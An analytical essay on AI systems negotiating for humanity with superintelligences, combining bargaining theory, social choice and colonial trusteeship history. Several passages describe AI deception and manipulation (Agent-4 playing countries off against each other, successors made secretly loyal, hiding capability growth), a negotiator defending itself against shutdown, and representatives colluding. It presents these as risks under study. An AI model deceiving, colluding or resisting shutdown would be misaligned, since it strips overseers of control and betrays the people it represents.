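The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber abilities, which would matter a lot to a representative that had to keep rivals out of its servers. There may be many such rivals, as *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

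Some inputs to AI research are already growing at the faster rate. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. This measures how much they use AI rather than how able it is, but if ability grew that fast, Kimi's three-month lag would become an eightfold gap.

### Growing stronger while promising restraint

If a representative is behind but catching up, its counterparts may also attack it before it matures. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Goldstein's argument about war between humans and AIs relies on the same idea.

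In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, war would destroy 20 and humans would win 5% of the time, so the counterpart expects 76 units from fighting. If a better representative will raise the humans' chance of winning to 45% within a year, humans will then expect 36 units from a war and won't accept less. The counterpart could then get at most 64 units from an agreement, so it does better by fighting now.

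Both sides would prefer a lasting division of 80 to 20, since a war now would leave humans with only 4 units on average. But the counterpart has no reason to believe that humans will keep accepting 20 once they could expect 36 from fighting. In this example, it attacks whenever the amount humans could expect from war is about to rise by more than the 20 units a war would destroy. A slower change would be less dangerous, because humans could give the counterpart a large share of each year's production while it was still strong.

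Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in the counterpart's position, because American computing power will soon leave them behind. The treaty addresses this by shutting down datacentres, which keeps Elara-3 from becoming strong enough to break the deal before the enforcer is ready. A representative could instead hide how fast it was improving, but then its counterparts would have less reason to believe anything else it told them.

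### Arriving after the others have agreed

A representative has the most to offer while the other AIs are still rivals. Suppose two equal AIs might fight over 100 units, and a war would again destroy 20. Each would expect 40 units from the war. If the representative's help would raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, that side would expect 56 units and the other 24. Both AIs therefore have reason to bid for its help.

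If the AIs have already agreed to take 50 each and built an enforcer, there is no war between them that the representative could decide. It can still trade with them or threaten them, but they don't need to give it more than they would lose by keeping it out. That may be very little if the representative is weak, and if it is growing quickly, they have a reason to stop it early.

Admitting a latecomer would also reopen the argument about who gives up what, and encourage the next latecomer to ask for admission. An enforcer like Consensus-1 might not allow the agreement to be changed.

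The AIs could agree in advance to reserve a share for latecomers, especially if none of them knew which would be late. Humans could ask for such a reserve while they still controlled the chip factories, even before they had an AI they trusted to claim it. Humans would still need a way to make the other AIs keep the promise.

### Slowing everyone down

The remaining option is to delay the negotiation. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", a story that recommends what governments should do and is not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through what the plan calls a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

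Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They also trace existing chips, partly through customer records, and expect to find 98.5% of them. They move these chips to licensed datacentres where each side can inspect the other's work.

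Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI ability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these AIs for alignment research inside secure datacentres.

The shared limit would stop either country's AIs from pulling ahead, which would remove the shift in power that makes promises hard to believe. The pause would give people time to solve alignment before anyone built an AI that could easily outbargain them. Humans might still need representatives afterwards. Alexander expects that countries or companies will give their aligned AIs different values, and that the AIs will settle the conflicts through bargaining that humans can't understand. But the AIs on the other side would then also be working for humans, so even if one group got a poor deal, the resources would go to other people.

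Plan A can't last indefinitely, because arms treaties collapse and better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AIs easier to train in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A commenter on the plan's announcement thought even this was too hopeful, because researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict the sharing of research. Another replied that if only the two governments knew the algorithm, each could run superintelligences without the other's knowledge. One of the plan's authors saw some benefit in restrictions but feared they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

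China has a clear reason to accept an enforced tie because it is behind, while the United States would have to give up a lead. Semafor reported early criticism from people who want faster AI development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. In the plan's own scenario, these critics would not be giving up growth, because the economy still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

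The bigger problem may be that the slowdown itself comes too late. Alexander says the technology for monitoring datacentres would take one or two years to get ready. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in the title of a forecast update that the intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, now looked likely in 2027.

The United States could slow down sooner by acting alone, without a treaty. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, is a temporary pause on improving the leading models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. But foreign developers could keep improving their models. At its recent pace, Kimi's developer would reach today's public frontier in about three months. An American representative would gain only if the pause did more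 to make it trustworthy than to strengthen its counterparts.

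## One representative or many

An American representative would speak for about 4% of the world's population. Safer-4 in *AI 2027* bargained for Americans and their allies, and Elara-3 held its quarter of space on their behalf, yet the other AIs treated each as the human side of the deal.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the committee in charge of Safer-3 asks in March 2028 whether it can rewrite the AI's goals to balance everyone's interests equally, and who "everyone" is. Possible answers are all humans, only Americans, or a compromise that gives each member's view equal weight. The committee mostly puts the question off because it has more pressing matters, and four months later Safer-4 divides up space.

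### Counting principals and representatives

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify cases of delegation by the number of humans and the number of AIs. Each label gives the number of humans first, so "multi/single" means several people or groups relying on one AI.

| | One AI | Several AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One principal** | Single/single: a government sends one negotiator | Single/multi: a government sends one AI to negotiate over chips and another over space |
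| **Several principals** | Multi/single: all countries share a representative | Multi/multi: each country sends its own |

An institution can count as a single principal if it is united and organised enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that test. The group in charge of the AIs in *AI 2027* hardly meets it, since a few of its members fantasise about taking over the world.

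An arrangement with one principal and one AI is also unlikely to last, according to Critch and Krueger. Outsiders will want a share of control over a powerful AI, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own. Humanity could therefore end up with many representatives even if no one planned it.

### When speaking together helps

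Suppose two groups of humans and a counterpart each own something essential to a project worth 100 units, so the project can't happen unless all three agree. If they bargain as equals, each gets about 33, and the humans get about 67 in total. If the two groups send one representative, there are only two parties and each gets 50, so the humans get about 17 units less than if they had bargained separately. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that bargaining as a group can hurt the group's members, an effect known as the joint-bargaining paradox.

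One explanation is that two separate parties have two chances to make proposals, while a merged party has only one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, studied a procedure in which larger groups make proposals more often. Under this procedure, the merged humans would again get 67 units. But the counterpart has no reason to accept a procedure that reduces its share by 17 units, and an AI could exploit any rule that gave more to the side with more members. If it split itself into nine copies, each with a veto, and bargained with one human representative, the copies would get 90 of the 100 units.

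Distrust within a group can also make bargaining together slightly worse for its members than bargaining separately. Vidal-Puga discusses an example in which two partners each get 1.25 by bargaining together and about 1.22 by bargaining separately. If private information reduces what the pair could produce without the third party by a fifth, each gets 1.125 by bargaining together and 1.135 by bargaining separately.

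A single representative does better when the counterpart needs only one of the two groups. Suppose both own chip factories and one factory is enough. The Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order of joining, gives the counterpart 67 and each group 17, so the humans get 33 together. If the groups bid against each other, they can undercut each other until they get almost nothing. A single representative for both factories would get 50. Similarly, in O'Brien and Shaffer's (2003) model of suppliers negotiating with one retailer, suppliers that merged took more of the profit.

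| What the counterpart needs | Two human representatives, together | One shared representative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups | 67 | 50 |
| Either group | 33, or almost nothing if they compete | 50 |

If humans don't know whether the counterpart will need both groups, separate representatives do better on average only when the chance that it will is above 50%, or above 75% if the groups would compete. A superintelligence would probably look hard for a substitute for anything a group could withhold, which favours a shared representative.

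Real bargainers don't always follow these calculations. In the experiment reported in *Unity suggests strength* (2003), two players could bargain with a third separately or as a joint venture. Theory predicted that they would stay separate, because only one of them stood to gain from joining, but a significant share joined anyway. Joining made no significant difference to the pair's own payoffs but lowered the third player's, because the pair wanted more and there were more conflicts, which could mean war in talks with a superintelligence.

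### The case for one

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 plays humans off against each other. It tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States wants to make them permanent client states, and offers its own help instead. The United States responds by setting aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen, including India and Brazil, refuse because they would still depend on America. Agent-4 would have had a weaker argument against a representative that those countries helped to control.

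A shared representative can also make a promise that is easier to believe. In the earlier example, a counterpart would accept a deal only if the risk of a breach was below one third. Suppose two groups of humans each have an independent 20% chance of breaking their promise, and either breach would ruin the deal. The counterpart would accept the promise from one group alone, but it refuses the deal with both because the risk that at least one breaks its promise is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

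Pooling resources also helps with building the representative. Elaris Labs succeeds with Elara-3 partly by using its competitor NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal workings, and the two companies later merge. Critch and Krueger argue that developers would feel less pressure to race if they could share control of one AI, since a developer that came second would still have a say.

They also expect shared control to restrain some kinds of recklessness. One government might accept a small risk of extinction to advance its political cause, and another might do the same for a different cause. If each needs the other's agreement to act, neither can easily impose that risk on everyone. But adding members can slow decisions or lead everyone to assume that somebody else is watching the risk.

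### The case for many

If humanity's only representative is faithless, nobody is left to object on humanity's behalf. Suppose each AI has an 80% chance of being faithful, and their faults are independent. With one representative, there is a 20% chance that a faithless AI signs the treaty. With three representatives, two of which must approve the treaty, the chance of a faithless majority is about 10%. With two representatives that must both approve, the chance that both are faithless falls to 4%, but there is a 36% chance that at least one is, and it could block a good treaty.

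These figures would be worse if the representatives were trained similarly, and the representatives might also collude. But they would at least have a chance to expose each other, a check that the principals of a single representative would not have.

The Foresight Institute, which promotes work on advanced technologies, prefers a world with many AIs that hold each other in check. Its model is the US Constitution, whose framers set institutions against each other instead of trying to design one with perfect goals. The institute's *Welcome New Players* also warns that a single dominant AI would be dangerous before it existed, because any nuclear power that expected someone else's AI to take over the world would have a reason to attack first. A country might see a representative "for humanity" as the same kind of threat if a rival controlled it.

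Such control would be very valuable, because once a treaty recognised one AI as humanity's representative, whoever instructed that AI would decide what happened to the whole human share of space. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a company's chief executive could gain this power through ordinary authority. If the AI followed his orders, he could tell it to make its successors secretly loyal to him, which would probably not be illegal. Those successors could then run a robot army with no human soldiers.

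In *AI 2027*, the committee guards against this by letting every member read the logs of all conversations with the AI and requiring the full committee to approve changes to its goals. These rules protect the members from one another but don't give anyone outside the committee a say. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee might eventually return power to democratic institutions or might keep it for good. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the story's two outcomes as extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power", although the representative is faithful in the second.

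Having several representatives makes it harder for one person to seize everything, but it wouldn't necessarily help most people, because each representative could answer to a different small group.

### Turning many wishes into one mandate

A shared representative needs a single set of instructions, and there may be no fair way to write them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions at once. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) lists them: the method must work for any set of rankings, no one person may always get their way, the group must prefer one option to another if everyone does, and the group's choice between two options must not depend on how people rank a third.

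Majority voting can go wrong. Suppose three equally large groups must decide whether humanity will settle its galaxies, leave them wild, or fill them with computers running digital minds.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | Settle | Wild | Minds |
| Group B | Wild | Minds | Settle |
| Group C | Minds | Settle | Wild |

Two groups out of three prefer settling to wilderness, two prefer wilderness to digital minds, and two prefer digital minds to settling. Whichever option the representative picks, a majority would prefer a different one. If it holds two votes in a row, with the winner of the first going on to the second, it can also obey both votes and still get any result it likes by choosing the order. To get digital minds, it puts settling against wilderness, and then the winner, settling, against digital minds.

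*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem applies even if the rule only has to pick a winner. Asking how strongly people feel works better, because Arrow's result depends on knowing only their rankings, as *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out. If the representative can also compare how much different people gain or lose, it can use fair rules that have no dictator, though people would then have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

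*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains a more encouraging theorem about such comparisons, which Harsanyi proved. The theorem assumes that the AI and the people it serves all make consistent choices under uncertainty, in the sense that expected utility theory requires, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever all those people do. It follows that the AI must be pursuing a weighted sum of what each person wants.

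The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Suppose 90 people would each gain 1 from one treaty and 10 people would each gain 20 from another. Adding up the gains favours the second treaty by 200 to 90. If the representative rescales the gains so that each person's best treaty counts as 1, the first wins by 90 to 10. Both methods treat everyone equally in some sense.

Harsanyi's theorem also requires people to have the same beliefs. Suppose two groups share 100 galaxies. One is 90% sure that a distant planet has life on it, and the other is 90% sure that it doesn't. They could take 50 galaxies each, or agree that whoever turns out to be right gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each group expects 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 galaxies from the bet, so both prefer it. A representative that adds up the two shares gets a total of 100 galaxies either way, whatever it believes about the planet, so it has no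 reason to choose the bet. If it does make the bet for them, it will later have to hold the losing group to it.

Humans could avoid much of this by dividing their share instead of agreeing on its use. Groups A, B and C could each take a third of the galaxies and do as they liked. That works less well for things they can't divide, such as the Earth's atmosphere or the decision whether to fight a war.

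### An agent for every person

Some writers propose giving each person a separate AI agent. They draw on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice bargaining is expensive and difficult, which is one reason governments set rules for everyone. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will greatly reduce the costs of bargaining. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions these agents as people's "faithful representatives", able to negotiate and verify for them.

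Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives examples of what this might be like. If your child has asthma, your agent asks diesel lorries for a higher fee to enter your street, and each lorry's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour, everyone's agents drop the price to clear her way to the hospital. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

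People with weaker agents would get worse deals, as the owners of weaker models did in Anthropic's office market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests an auction based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Every person's agent gets the same amount of a special currency and bids for shared resources such as computing power. The result is fair, by Dworkin's standard, if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. A similar auction could divide humanity's galaxies without requiring people to agree on how to use them. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly with the same budget.

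Personal agents look much weaker when a superintelligence is buying up the sources of human power piece by piece. Suppose 100 people each own one share of the chip factories, and each share sold weakens humanity's position, leaving every one of them 0.02 units worse off. The superintelligence offers 0.1 units for each share. Each owner gains 0.08 by selling, whatever the others do, so every agent sells its owner's share. Each owner gets 0.1 from the sale but loses 2 from the 100 sales combined, a net loss of 1.9, even though every agent served its owner faithfully.

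*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that replace workers with AI. Even if every worker had an agent to bargain with the employer, the harm that companies do to one another would remain, because no worker's contract covers it. The companies could try to bargain among themselves, but each would do better by leaving any agreement they made, even if negotiating were free.

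Krier argues that agents can solve problems of this kind by forming coalitions very quickly. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a single price. The chip owners would also need a coalition, and some way to stop its members from selling privately. Krier accepts that a state must enforce such contracts and that nobody can bargain over threats like an engineered plague. He also notes that somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and in a negotiation with superintelligences that may be the main dispute.

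Deals that are each acceptable can together produce an outcome nobody chose. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, observes that people authorise their agents' deals but not the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of them.

### A council with one negotiator

Humans might get the advantages of both arrangements if many representatives instructed one negotiator. Krier describes a small version of this for homeowners facing a developer. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, all the homeowners are paid the same price, so overstating their minimum doesn't raise their payment and may prevent the deal.

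A council of human groups could speak to a counterpart in this way, so the counterpart couldn't play them off against each other. The council would still fail to reach an agreement if the groups' minimum demands added up to more than the counterpart would give. Giving every member a veto also makes failure more likely in other ways. If each of ten members independently had a 95% chance of approving a good treaty, all ten would approve it only about 60% of the time.

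Critch and Krueger discuss how a group might keep control of such an AI. The group could require several members to enter their passwords before the AI runs, or give each member a separate physical part of the system. It might also let any member shut the AI down alone, though a member could abuse that power once society depended on the AI.

The council would also need to be able to talk in private. A member who suspects that the negotiator is misaligned may hesitate to propose shutting it down if it might hear, because the proposal could fail and the negotiator could then protect itself. But an AI that serves a council has to understand how its members argue and reach decisions, or it can't fill the gaps in their instructions. Critch and Krueger recognise that these two aims conflict. A superintelligence that understood the members well enough to serve them could probably guess what they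 were saying in private.

### People with no agent, future generations and animals

Any system of agents favours people who have an agent. Baronchelli cites research in which AI assistants, choosing between comparable products and papers, favoured AI-written descriptions more than human judges did. People who wrote for themselves could therefore lose out before any bargaining began. Krier suggests that governments could pay for basic agents, as they pay for public defenders, or create a legal "right to an agent". That would help people who want an agent and can't afford one. Tomašev and colleagues note that others may not want one, and their interests would need some other protection.

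Future people will live under a treaty far longer than those who sign it, and they can't instruct a representative. Weighing their interests is awkward because the treaty affects how many of them there will be. If it led to 8 trillion future lives and each counted as much as one of the 8 billion people alive today, the living would have about 0.1% of the total weight. If they counted for nothing, the representative could trade away future people's galaxies for a slightly more comfortable century for the living. A council could instead include a guardian for future people with a veto over irreversible clauses, though they couldn't dismiss a guardian that served them badly.

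Animals have wishes now, and an advocate could learn a good deal about those wishes by watching what animals seek and avoid. Animals can't authorise the advocate or complain about its work, so humans would have to appoint it and decide how much its objections counted. Without an advocate, a treaty that left the Earth to humans would also leave them in control of the animals, and a counterpart that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to object.

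## Peoples represented by stronger powers: trusteeships and protectorates

Humans who appointed an advocate for animals would be deciding who should speak for the animals and on what terms, as powerful states have often done to weaker peoples. Some of those states' arrangements lasted for decades and ended in court. Their records are probably the best evidence of how people fare when a much stronger party represents them.

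### Deals made without the people concerned

Ruthenis's imaginary tribe lost its land because two rival nations talked to each other more than to the tribe. Something similar happened to much of Africa after the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. Fourteen states, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, met to secure free trade on the Congo and to agree on rules for claiming African territory without fighting one another. They consulted no African representatives, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*. The conference drew no specific borders, but it decided that a state could no longer support a claim just by raising a flag and had to establish real authority there. The rule lowered the risk of war among the claimants, but gave each of them a reason to push inland.

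In Article 6 of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database), the powers promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and improve their well-being. But they made this promise to one another, so the inhabitants had no right to enforce it. The Act treated traders better. Anyone wronged by an official of a planned river commission could complain through his country's consul, but this did not help people whose country had no consul.

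At a side event, the powers agreed to recognise the Congo as the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium. His agents used hostage-taking, mutilation and killing to force people to collect rubber. The other signatories could have objected but did little for years. Missionaries, whom Article 6 also protected, helped expose the abuses, and Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908.

Some African rulers chose a representative, though usually from a weak position. Britain made about 350 treaties with local chiefs in the Niger delta. In September 1884, the Kings and Chiefs of Old Calabar, in what is now Nigeria, accepted Queen Victoria's "gracious favour and protection". In return, they agreed not to correspond or make treaties with any other power without British approval. The chiefs had appointed Britain to handle their foreign relations, but British officials answered to the government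 in London. In 1913, Britain ceded the chiefs' territory on the Bakassi Peninsula to Germany without their consent.

Nigeria challenged that transfer almost a century later, in the International Court of Justice's *Land and Maritime Boundary between Cameroon and Nigeria* (2002). It argued that Britain could not give away land it had only promised to protect. The Court disagreed and found that Bakassi belonged to Cameroon. It noted, among other reasons, that it had seen no evidence that the chiefs protested in 1913 and no record of the continuing meetings it would expect between a protector and rulers who had kept their sovereignty.

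Al-Khasawneh (2002), in *Separate opinion of Judge Al-Khasawneh*, accepted the result because Nigeria had long treated Bakassi as Cameroon's, but rejected this part of the reasoning. He argued that the chiefs, though weak, could still make a treaty, and that Britain was bound by its terms. He thought the Court had failed to answer a question from Nigeria's lawyer: "Who gave Great Britain the right to give away Bakassi?"

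The chiefs had promised not to approach other powers without British permission, so they could hardly have asked one for help, yet their silence then counted against them. Humans who let one AI handle all their contact with other AIs could also find it hard to show that they had ever objected.

Al-Khasawneh also describes a treaty between Italy and Ethiopia whose two language versions differed. In the Italian text, Emperor Menelik consented to use Italy for his negotiations with other powers, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. Menelik denounced the treaty, and Ethiopia kept its independence by defeating an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. People reading a superintelligence's summary of its own treaty could face the same kind of mistranslation, and they probably could not resist the consequences by force.

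### The sacred trust

After the First World War, the victorious powers took over Germany's colonies and some Ottoman lands as League of Nations mandates, which they were supposed to govern for the inhabitants. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described these peoples as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world and called their well-being a "sacred trust of civilisation". The powers chose the trustees, and each trustee sent yearly reports to a League commission, which could question officials but did not visit the territories. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the trustee that governed them, even when the complaint was about that trustee.

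The United Nations replaced most of the remaining mandates with trusteeships, whose stated aims included self-government or independence. Half the members of its Trusteeship Council governed no trust territory. The Council could receive petitions directly and send missions to inspect conditions. All eleven trust territories eventually became independent or joined another state.

The last was Palau, one of the Pacific islands that the United States governed as a "strategic" trusteeship. The UN Security Council, where the United States had a veto, supervised this trusteeship. The right of petition was also of limited use. In 1954, Marshall Islanders, who lived under the same trusteeship, petitioned the UN to stop American nuclear tests, but the tests continued until 1958.

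Palau's voters had more influence over how the arrangement ended. Their constitution restricted nuclear weapons, and a planned agreement with the United States needed approval from three quarters of voters to override that restriction. After repeated votes fell short, Palauans lowered the threshold to a simple majority in 1992, and the agreement passed the following year. Palau became independent in October 1994, with the United States still responsible for its defence.

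### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres that was rich in phosphate, a fertiliser. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992) describes how Britain, Australia and New Zealand ran it. In July 1919, more than a year before the League of Nations granted the mandate, the three countries agreed on how to mine the phosphate. Three commissioners, one from each country, owned the deposits. They had to supply the three countries' farms first, at close to cost price, and held any surplus in trust for the three governments, not for the Nauruans. Australia always appointed the island's administrator, who took his instructions from the Australian government.

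UN supervision gave the Nauruans a place to complain. In 1965, their local council told a visiting mission that the trustees must restore the land, which mining had left useless. The mission made no recommendation because its members were not experts, but in 1966 the General Assembly called on the trustees to restore the island "irrespective of the cost involved". India, Liberia and the Soviet Union also raised the issue at the UN. They had no stake in the phosphate, but probably welcomed a chance to criticise colonial rule. The trustees commissioned a study but did not accept responsibility for restoring the land.

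In 1967, the three governments agreed to sell the phosphate industry to the Nauruans, who became independent in January 1968. During the talks, the governments proposed a clause stating that the financial terms covered restoration. The Nauruans would not drop their claim, and their head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, put it on record at the UN.

In 1989, Nauru sued Australia over the third of the island mined before July 1967. Australia replied that the Nauruans had given up the claim, that the end of the trusteeship had extinguished it, and that they had waited too long. The Court rejected all three arguments in 1992, relying heavily on what the Nauruans had said before independence. It could hear the case only because Nauru had become a state. While the trusteeship lasted, the Nauruans could complain to the UN but couldn't take their trustee to the Court.

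The two countries settled before the Court ruled on whether Australia had done wrong. Under the *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993), published by PacLII, Australia agreed to pay A$57 million by August 1994 and A$2.5 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for twenty years. The total of A$107 million was little more than the A$91 million the Nauruans had quoted for restoration in 1966, though prices had risen several-fold. Australia admitted no responsibility, and Nauru gave up all further claims against the three governments. According to PM Transcripts, when Australia's prime minister was asked whether the money would restore the mined third of the island, he said its use was a matter for Nauru's president.

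Nauru's wealth after independence suggests how much the earlier arrangement had taken from it. Phosphate exports made its 10,000 people the richest in the world per head, The Independent reported. But the phosphate ran out, and Nauru's own governments lost much of what they had saved. National Indigenous Times' *Nauru accepts deportees from Australia as 'non-citizen residents'* describes a deal, reportedly worth A$2.5 billion over 30 years, under which Australia pays Nauru to take people Australia wants to remove. Nauru can now refuse terms from Australia, its former trustee, but doing so would be very expensive.

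### Who may sue a trustee

South Africa held the League's mandate for neighbouring South West Africa, now Namibia. When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa refused to put the territory under UN trusteeship and later extended apartheid to it. The inhabitants could not sue because they had no state. In 1960, two former League members, Ethiopia and Liberia, sued South Africa under the mandate.

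The International Court of Justice agreed in 1962 that it could hear Ethiopia and Liberia's case against South Africa. Four years later, its judges split seven to seven, and the president used his casting vote to reject the claims. *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* records the Court's finding that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the matter. The Court reasoned that South Africa had owed its duties as trustee to the League as a body, not to its individual members. The League no longer existed, so nobody was left who could enforce those duties in court. AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments, complained that after so much effort and expense the Court had not even decided whether apartheid broke the mandate.

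The UN then tried to remove the trustee. In October 1966, the General Assembly declared the mandate over, and it later created a council to run the territory, but South Africa kept the council out. In 1971, at the Security Council's request, the Court gave an advisory opinion that South Africa was there illegally and had to leave. An advisory opinion doesn't require a plaintiff, which avoided the problem of 1966, but it isn't binding, and South Africa stayed. Namibia became independent only in 1990, after a long guerrilla war and years of diplomatic pressure.

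An agreement among superintelligences could have the same gap. If it let only one body hear complaints against humanity's representative, and that body later merged with another AI or shut down, the representative might still have duties that nobody could enforce.

### A trustee that makes its own rules

The United States has acted as trustee for the Native nations within its borders while also making the laws and running the courts that govern the trust. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on their land. Chief Justice John Marshall called them a "domestic dependent nation" and said their relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. But he ruled that the Court could not hear their case because they were not a foreign state.

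A year later, the Court gave the ruling the Cherokee had wanted, in a case brought by a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. It held that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, and the federal government did not stop it.

In 1835, the United States found a small group of Cherokee willing to sign a treaty giving up the Cherokee Nation's land in the southeast. The Cherokee government had not authorised them, and thousands of Cherokee petitioned against the treaty, but the Senate approved it. Soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died. Salkin's account of representation suggests that the United States had made the group a spokesman for the Cherokee by treating it as one.

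A later failure was less dramatic but lasted longer. From 1887, the federal government divided many reservations into individual plots, held them in trust, and collected the owners' income from grazing, timber and oil. Its records were so poor that it could not say how much it owed them. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996, two years after Congress had passed a law requiring a proper accounting. The government agreed in 2009 to settle for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders and their legal costs, and most of the rest was to buy back plots that inheritance had split among many owners. Nobody ever established the true debt. Because the government was responsible for the records, its poor record-keeping also made its other failures harder to prove.

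### What went with better results

Samoa allows an unusually direct comparison of League and UN oversight, because New Zealand governed it under both. In the 1920s, a Samoan movement called the Mau protested against New Zealand's rule. The League's commission took New Zealand's side, and in 1929 New Zealand police killed several people at a Mau march, including a high chief. After the Second World War, Samoan leaders petitioned the UN for self-government. A UN mission visited in 1947, and New Zealand gave Samoans a growing role in government until independence in 1962. Direct petitions and visits probably helped, but attitudes to empire had also changed.

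Somalia shows the value of fixing a date for independence in advance. In 1950, the UN made Italy the trustee of its former colony for ten years, and an advisory council from three other countries sat in the capital. Somalia became independent in July 1960, slightly ahead of schedule. Because the date was set, Italy could not keep postponing independence by saying that Somalis weren't ready. The deadline did not guarantee good government after independence, and the army seized power in 1969.

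| | Who supervised the representative | Where the people could complain | Planned end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old Calabar | Nobody outside Britain | To Britain | None |
| Native nations | American courts and Congress | To American courts and Congress | None |
| South West Africa after 1946 | The UN, which South Africa defied | To the UN | None that South Africa accepted |
| Nauru after 1947 | The UN | To the UN | Self-government, with no date |
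| Somalia after 1950 | The UN, with a council in the capital | To the UN | Ten years |

The peoples in the lower rows generally did better, but with only five cases, we can't separate the effects of these protections from those of the general collapse of colonial empires. South West Africa also shows that supervision achieves little when the trustee can ignore it. Outsiders seem to have helped most when they had their own reasons to keep pressing, as African governments opposed to apartheid did. The powers at Berlin had a right to object to Leopold's conduct but little reason to do so.

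### How an AI trustee would differ

Almost every trustee here wanted something from its wards or their territory, such as cheap fertiliser, land or a military base. A fully aligned AI would have no such interests of its own, which would remove the most obvious cause of these failures. But people would have to know that their AI was fully aligned. Colonial officials also said they were acting for their wards' good, and some certainly believed it.

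An AI can also be perfectly faithful to people other than those it is supposed to represent. Australia's administrator on Nauru may have followed his instructions exactly, but they came from Australia, not from the Nauruans. An American AI like Safer-4 would be the same kind of trustee for people outside the United States.

The analogy is weaker for supervision, which looks harder in the AI case. The UN's members included states as powerful as any trustee, but perhaps only other AIs could supervise a superintelligent representative, and most of them might not care what happened to humans. They would have a reason to report a betrayal of humans if it also threatened their own share of the agreement, so humans would be safer if the same enforcement system protected everyone's share.

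The biggest difference from AI representation is that wards could take over from their trustees. The Nauruans were as intelligent as the Australians but lacked power and legal standing. Once they had a state, they could hire professors from Oxford and Sydney to argue their case. Humans might never be able to follow a negotiation among superintelligences, so nobody could set a date for them to take over. They could still limit each appointment to, say, ten years and make the representative seek a new mandate. But this would help only if they had a suitable replacement and the old representative gave up its power, as South Africa refused to do.

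Humans also couldn't count on suing afterwards. Nauru won compensation 25 years after its trusteeship ended, but a trusteeship over humanity might never end. People would need a way to complain and win compensation during the trusteeship, perhaps from property the representative didn't control. They could also follow the example of DeRoburt, who accepted independence without signing away a claim his people couldn't yet enforce.
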